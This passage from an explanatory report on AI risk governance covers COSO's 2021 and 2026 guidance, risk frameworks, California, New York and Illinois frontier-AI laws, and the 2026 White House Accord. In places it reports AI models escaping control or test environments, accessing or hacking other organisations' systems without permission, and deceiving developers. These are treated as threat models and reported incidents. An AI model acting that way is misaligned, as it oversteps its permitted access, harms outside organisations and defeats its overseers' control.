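- A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example how often users manage to get round them.

If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one. In one fictional example, development of a model that solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark may continue only if the developer maintains a specified level of security. That combination is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If the safeguards fall short, development must stop until they improve. Campos and colleagues require developers to stop under stated conditions, while the 2021 paper treats holding back mainly as a habit too harmful for companies to keep.

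A frontier developer also has to act earlier than the life insurer in the earlier example, which could wait for its error rate to rise and then retrain the model because each mistake was small and most were reversible. The developer cannot wait for a first disaster, and Campos and colleagues point out that a model might escape control during training, before release. They therefore want developers to do most of the risk management work before the final training run and to repeat the tests during training and after release.

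They keep much of COSO's organisational advice. They cite the 2017 framework when they recommend that named senior managers own particular risks and that staff can report bad news upwards quickly. They also insist that a chief risk officer should not take the risky decisions, a separation that the first of the 2021 paper's five next steps blurs. A developer could reasonably use COSO to arrange its committees and something like their framework to decide what those committees may approve.

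The weak point is measurement. Campos and colleagues concede that researchers don't yet understand in detail how AI would cause large harms, and that current methods cannot rigorously show that a set of safeguards keeps risk below a given tolerance. Nobody can yet confidently supply a figure like the 1 in 1,000 in the invented example. A regulator that set a limit of 1 in 10,000 would have trouble telling whether a developer had met it.

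### California's SB 53 and similar laws

State legislators have settled part of the question of which harms count. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes from a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

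- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information already public in similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The statute also excludes a fall in share value from damage to property, whereas the 2021 paper lists lost shareholder value among its four consequences. In the invented example, SB 53 would cover the deaths and wrecked property outside the developer but not the fall in its share price.

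The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It therefore does not cover most companies that only use such a model, including nearly all of the 2021 paper's audience. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside assessors and how they protect a model from theft. They must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

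SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a danger. Large developers must give them an anonymous reporting channel, and the reports must reach the directors at least quarterly. Managers cannot simply close this channel, whereas the 2021 paper relies on a company's willingness to pass bad news upwards.

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's scheme. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, and the Illinois definition is "virtually identical", according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws differ mainly in timing and enforcement.

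| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

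The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. In November 2026 the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

These laws require developers to consider harm outside the company, but each developer sets its own thresholds for acceptable risk and must then comply with them. A developer could publish a framework that permits the invented release and stay within the law. If it broke its own rules, a first penalty of $1 million would be 0.5% of what the release earns. Publicity and the difficulty of defending a lax framework in court after a disaster may restrain developers more than the fines.

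The definitions also miss some serious events. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that an incident involving OpenAI fell outside SB 53. Such gaps are likely because the statute generally makes a developer's loss of control over a model reportable only if the model kills or injures somebody, does harm on the catastrophic scale, or deceives the developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that cost a company $100 million and hurt nobody might meet none of these conditions.

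Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on measures including compulsory outside verification and kill switches. The state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards in November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CBS News reports in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) that California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development through "speed limits".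 A binding standard of this kind would move California closer to the arrangement that Campos and colleagues prefer, in which somebody other than the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

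## 2021 to 2026: reception, evidence and COSO's guidance on generative AI

### The compliance press

The 2021 guidance was read mainly by people who already worked with COSO's frameworks. Radical Compliance's *Grappling With Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a blog post from the week after publication, calls it "certainly worth a read" for anyone who wants to see the twenty principles applied to AI. The post gives more space to the guidance's prediction that, over the next ten years, companies would increasingly use AI for things humans cannot do because the patterns are too subtle for them.

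Radical Compliance expected this to be harder than checking data and models. A company can test a model by running data through it and looking at the results, but testing can't settle whether a drug company should let AI choose its products or whether a drone should decide by itself to kill a suspected terrorist.

The drone and the drug company raise different problems. Humans have always made decisions about killing in war, so the issue with the drone is whether to delegate them. When the drug company's AI ranks chemical compounds by features that no scientist can see, nobody can check the ranking by looking at it. The guidance helps somewhat with delegation, since it asks boards to decide which uses need senior oversight, but it helps less with results that humans cannot check.

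The post also paraphrases "societal stresses", one of the paper's five risks, as "social resistance" to AI. The paraphrase describes an obstacle for the company, though the original term may refer to a harm to society.

Jonny Frank and Michael Costa, partners at the consulting firm StoneTurn, later wrote a step-by-step guide for the trade publication Compliance Week. They call the 2021 paper a roadmap that predates the excitement about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. But they organise their steps around COSO's internal control framework, because compliance officers design and test controls every day and may find enterprise risk management too broad.

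They would ask a company to list every use of AI, along with its objective, the decisions it influences and its owners. Staff from different departments then meet for an hour or two to work out what could go wrong. The company next assesses inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls. If that risk is within its appetite, the company can move on and focus on greater risks. Otherwise, it assesses its controls as a set and records whether anyone has tested them.

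Frank and Costa add that written records protect a company when a risk materialises, because they show that the company considered the risk, even if it misjudged it. That is a good reason to keep records, but they do little for a customer whom the model has wrongly refused. Frank and Costa also expect that most companies have not yet tested their AI controls. Neither their article nor the blog post describes a company that had tried the guidance, so the approval in both rests on how sensible the advice looks.

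### Evidence on the three lines model and COSO's framework

Many organisations use the three lines model, which the guidance recommends. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of whom said their organisation followed the model. The true share of companies was probably lower, because the survey left out respondents who did not know the model and because internal auditors tend to work at organisations that already have a third line, which is internal audit.

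Jonas Schuett, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. Researchers who surveyed 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But a recent audit may lower the risk managers perceive without lowering the actual risk.

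Schuett offers some tentative reasons for the gap. Researchers cannot easily assign companies at random to use the model. Companies also implement it in different ways, which makes them hard to compare (Schuett credits this argument to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model). Because practitioners care mostly about financial performance, academics have an incentive to study that instead. The model's failure to prevent past scandals is weak evidence against it, since the companies involved may have implemented it badly.

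Critics have more specific complaints, which Schuett takes seriously. Managers in the first line often earn more by taking risks than by reducing them. Risk staff may lack the expertise to challenge these managers, or see only what the first line chooses to show. When several groups share responsibility for a risk, each may assume another is dealing with it.

Schuett nevertheless recommends the model to leading AI companies, and is more interested in harm to society than in harm to the companies. The model could expose risks that nobody is managing. Internal auditors could discover that a safety procedure doesn't work in practice, and give directors information that has not passed through the executives. Outside auditors can do some of this, but they may lack context, and companies may not want to show them unreleased research. Schuett concedes that the case is theoretical. It is still reasonable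 for a company with no independent internal check, because such a check costs little compared with training a frontier model.

Leen Paape and Roland Speklé tested COSO's ERM framework more directly in *The Adoption and Design of Enterprise Risk Management Practices* (2012), a survey of 825 organisations based in the Netherlands. They found no evidence that applying the framework made risk management more effective, by the organisations' own assessment. They also found no support for COSO's emphasis on explicit risk appetite and tolerance. Organisations that assessed and reported risks more often, or used quantitative methods, did rate their risk management as more effective.

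The study covers the 2004 framework and relies on self-assessment, so it cannot show that the 2017 version fails. It does suggest that a company short of time should start with the repeated testing and reporting in the 2021 guidance, and spend less time on the wording of its risk appetite statement.

Boards have begun to pay more attention to AI. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025) cites a survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors in which more than 62% of directors said their boards set aside agenda time for it. *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (Henderson, 2026) cites a finding by the accounting firm EY that nearly half of Fortune 100 companies disclosed board oversight of AI risk in 2025, triple the number in 2024. These figures measure agenda time and disclosure, not whether boards find out about problems such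 as model drift.

### From enterprise risk to internal control

COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* on 23 February 2026. Three of its five authors are academics, one works at EY, and one works in the finance department of Meta, which develops frontier models. The guidance is meant for companies that use generative AI, including their finance staff and auditors.

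The 2026 paper uses COSO's 2013 internal control framework, which has five components and 17 principles, instead of the ERM framework used in the 2021 guidance. It starts with a particular task that AI performs and explains how the company can rely on the result, whereas the 2021 guidance started with directors and strategy. It still advises companies to consider whether generative AI is the right tool, since simpler automation is sometimes more reliable.

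| Component | Principles | Examples for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | 1–5 | Give each tool a named owner; set rules on which data staff may enter |
| Risk assessment | 6–9 | State acceptable and unacceptable uses; reassess when a supplier changes its model |
| Control activities | 10–12 | Match the amount of human review to the risk; require approval for changes to prompts |
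| Information and communication | 13–15 | Keep prompts, outputs and model versions; tell users about known limitations |
| Monitoring activities | 16–17 | Track accuracy; run simulated attacks; record faults and their causes |

COSO classifies AI by what it does, because products and suppliers change quickly. It distinguishes eight types of capability and sets out separate risks, controls and suggested metrics for each.

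| Capability | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reads details from customers' emails | It misreads a field, or the company loses track of where the data came from |
| Data transformation and integration | Puts several shops' product categories into one format | A small error silently corrupts a large dataset |
| Transaction processing and reconciliation | Matches invoices to purchase orders | It repeats the same mistake thousands of times |
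| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Gathers ledger data, runs checks and assigns follow-up work | It sends work to somebody who should not approve it |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Predicts customer demand | Managers trust an invented or outdated claim |
| Monitoring and continuous review | Looks for signs of equipment failure in sensor data | Staff receive so many false alarms that they miss a real one |
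| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Condenses a new privacy regulation | The summary leaves out something important |
| Human–AI collaboration | Writes code that a programmer reviews | Staff enter confidential data or accept the output unchecked |

COSO also lists seven risks that apply across these types: poor or untraceable data, unreliable output, opacity, breaches of security and privacy, bias, dependence on suppliers, and governance that cannot keep up with the technology.

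Its main rule follows from the second of these. Generative AI produces probable answers and can be "confidently wrong", so companies should treat its outputs "as claims requiring validation". Accountants already treat expense claims this way when they ask for receipts.

### An agent that matches payments

COSO illustrates the rule with an AI agent that reconciles accounts. The agent may post a match to the books only if the match breaks no policy and the agent's confidence exceeds a threshold the company has validated. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to decide. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, documented evidence, a sample check afterwards and regular monitoring.

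COSO gives no figures, so suppose a company uses an agent to match 10,000 payments to invoices each month. The agent's confidence is above 0.95 for 9,000 of them, but 200 of those exceed the company's limit for automatic posting. The agent posts the remaining 8,800, and staff review the other 1,200. At five minutes each, the reviews take 100 hours.

The agent's confidence score is also an output, so the company has to validate it. The company runs the agent on old payments whose correct matches it already knows and finds that 0.2% of the matches scored above 0.95 are wrong. It can therefore expect about 18 wrong entries a month.

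A manager now proposes lowering the threshold to 0.90, which would let the agent post another 800 payments. In the test on old payments, 2% of the matches between 0.90 and 0.95 were wrong.

| | Threshold of 0.95 | Threshold of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments posted automatically | 8,800 | 9,600 |
| Payments reviewed by staff | 1,200 | 400 |
| Staff time | 100 hours | 33 hours |
| Expected wrong entries | 18 | 34 |
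| Error rate among automatic entries | 0.20% | 0.35% |

The change would save 67 hours of work and nearly double the number of wrong entries. The overall error rate would still look low because it combines the 800 worse matches with 8,800 safer ones. The manager whose budget gains from the saving should therefore not approve the change alone. COSO warns of "threshold creep", in which a company gradually automates more than it should.

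The sample taken after the change can also mislead. If the company checks 100 of the 9,600 automatic entries, it will find no errors about seven times in ten. If it instead checks 100 of the 800 newly admitted entries, it will find none only about one time in eight. COSO expects a company to explain its sampling when it relies on AI as evidence that a financial control works, but does not say how large the sample should be or where to take it from.

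The rule suits this task because an accountant can open the invoice and see whether it matches. A forecast of next year's demand has no such document to check it against. For forecasts, COSO recommends citing sources, recording reviewers' disagreements and comparing predictions with what later happened. Because that comparison has to wait for the outcome, a company may act on a bad forecast for months before it finds out. COSO also suggests comparing the outputs of several independent models, which would catch some errors but could miss those that the models share because they learned from similar data.

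### More specific, with a narrower range

The 2026 paper settles several practical matters that the 2021 guidance left open. Its sample inventory entry lists a system's purpose, owner, data sources, model, location and importance. Another example shows how long a problem may last before the company acts. After a forecasting model misses its tolerance in two consecutive periods, the company retrains it or returns to an earlier version. In a case about contracts, a legal team finds that a supplier's update has made a tool less accurate and reverses the update within 24 hours.

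COSO still leaves most numerical limits to the company, but it suggests what to measure for each type of capability, such as how long exceptions wait for review or how many summaries need correction. Auditors would therefore have more evidence to question a lax limit.

However, the paper covers a narrower range of risks. It drops "societal stresses" from the list and shows social impacts only in a diagram of a separate governance model. Most of its examples concern errors in accounts, contracts and company communications. It does add dependence on suppliers, which matters more when companies rent a general-purpose model than when they build their own.

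COSO treats autonomous agents similarly. It warns that an agent could misapply a policy or send work to the wrong reviewer. It mentions agents with "excessive agency" in a discussion of fraud, but does not consider an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers. Its guidance on generative AI is mainly a manual for controlling office work. COSO published two other papers in 2026, on board oversight and on ERM in practice.

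### The White House Accord reaches the boardroom

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents during testing.

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). The voluntary accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. These layers closely resemble the arrangements that COSO and the IIA recommend.

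| Layer | What the accord asks for | Nearest equivalent in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment | First line |
| 2 | An internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes problems | Second line or internal audit |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | External assurance |
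| 4 | An independent board committee that receives reports from all of them | The board |

The risks differ from those in COSO's papers. Mascellino reports that the first layer covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that companies should ensure their models do not hack other systems. Such dangers also appear in companies' documents for investors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

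Accounting firms quickly took up the subject. Two days after the signing, EY published Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues' *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (2026), which is addressed to companies and covers controls, independent assurance and board oversight. In November, it published Smith, Link and colleagues' *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026), on how boards can strengthen AI governance through "more active oversight". Corporate risk advice therefore now covers frontier AI, at least as a topic. EY has a commercial interest in the subject, since the accord's third layer could create work for firms that sell assurance.

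The accord gives a board committee a direct way to learn about problems. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the committee had received those warnings, it could have questioned the executives. But the four layers only specify who checks the controls, not how much risk the committee should accept.

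They also leave open who may act as the outside auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify what qualifications the auditor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound because a firm could help a developer design its safety controls, agree to examine only some of them and then issue a favourable report.
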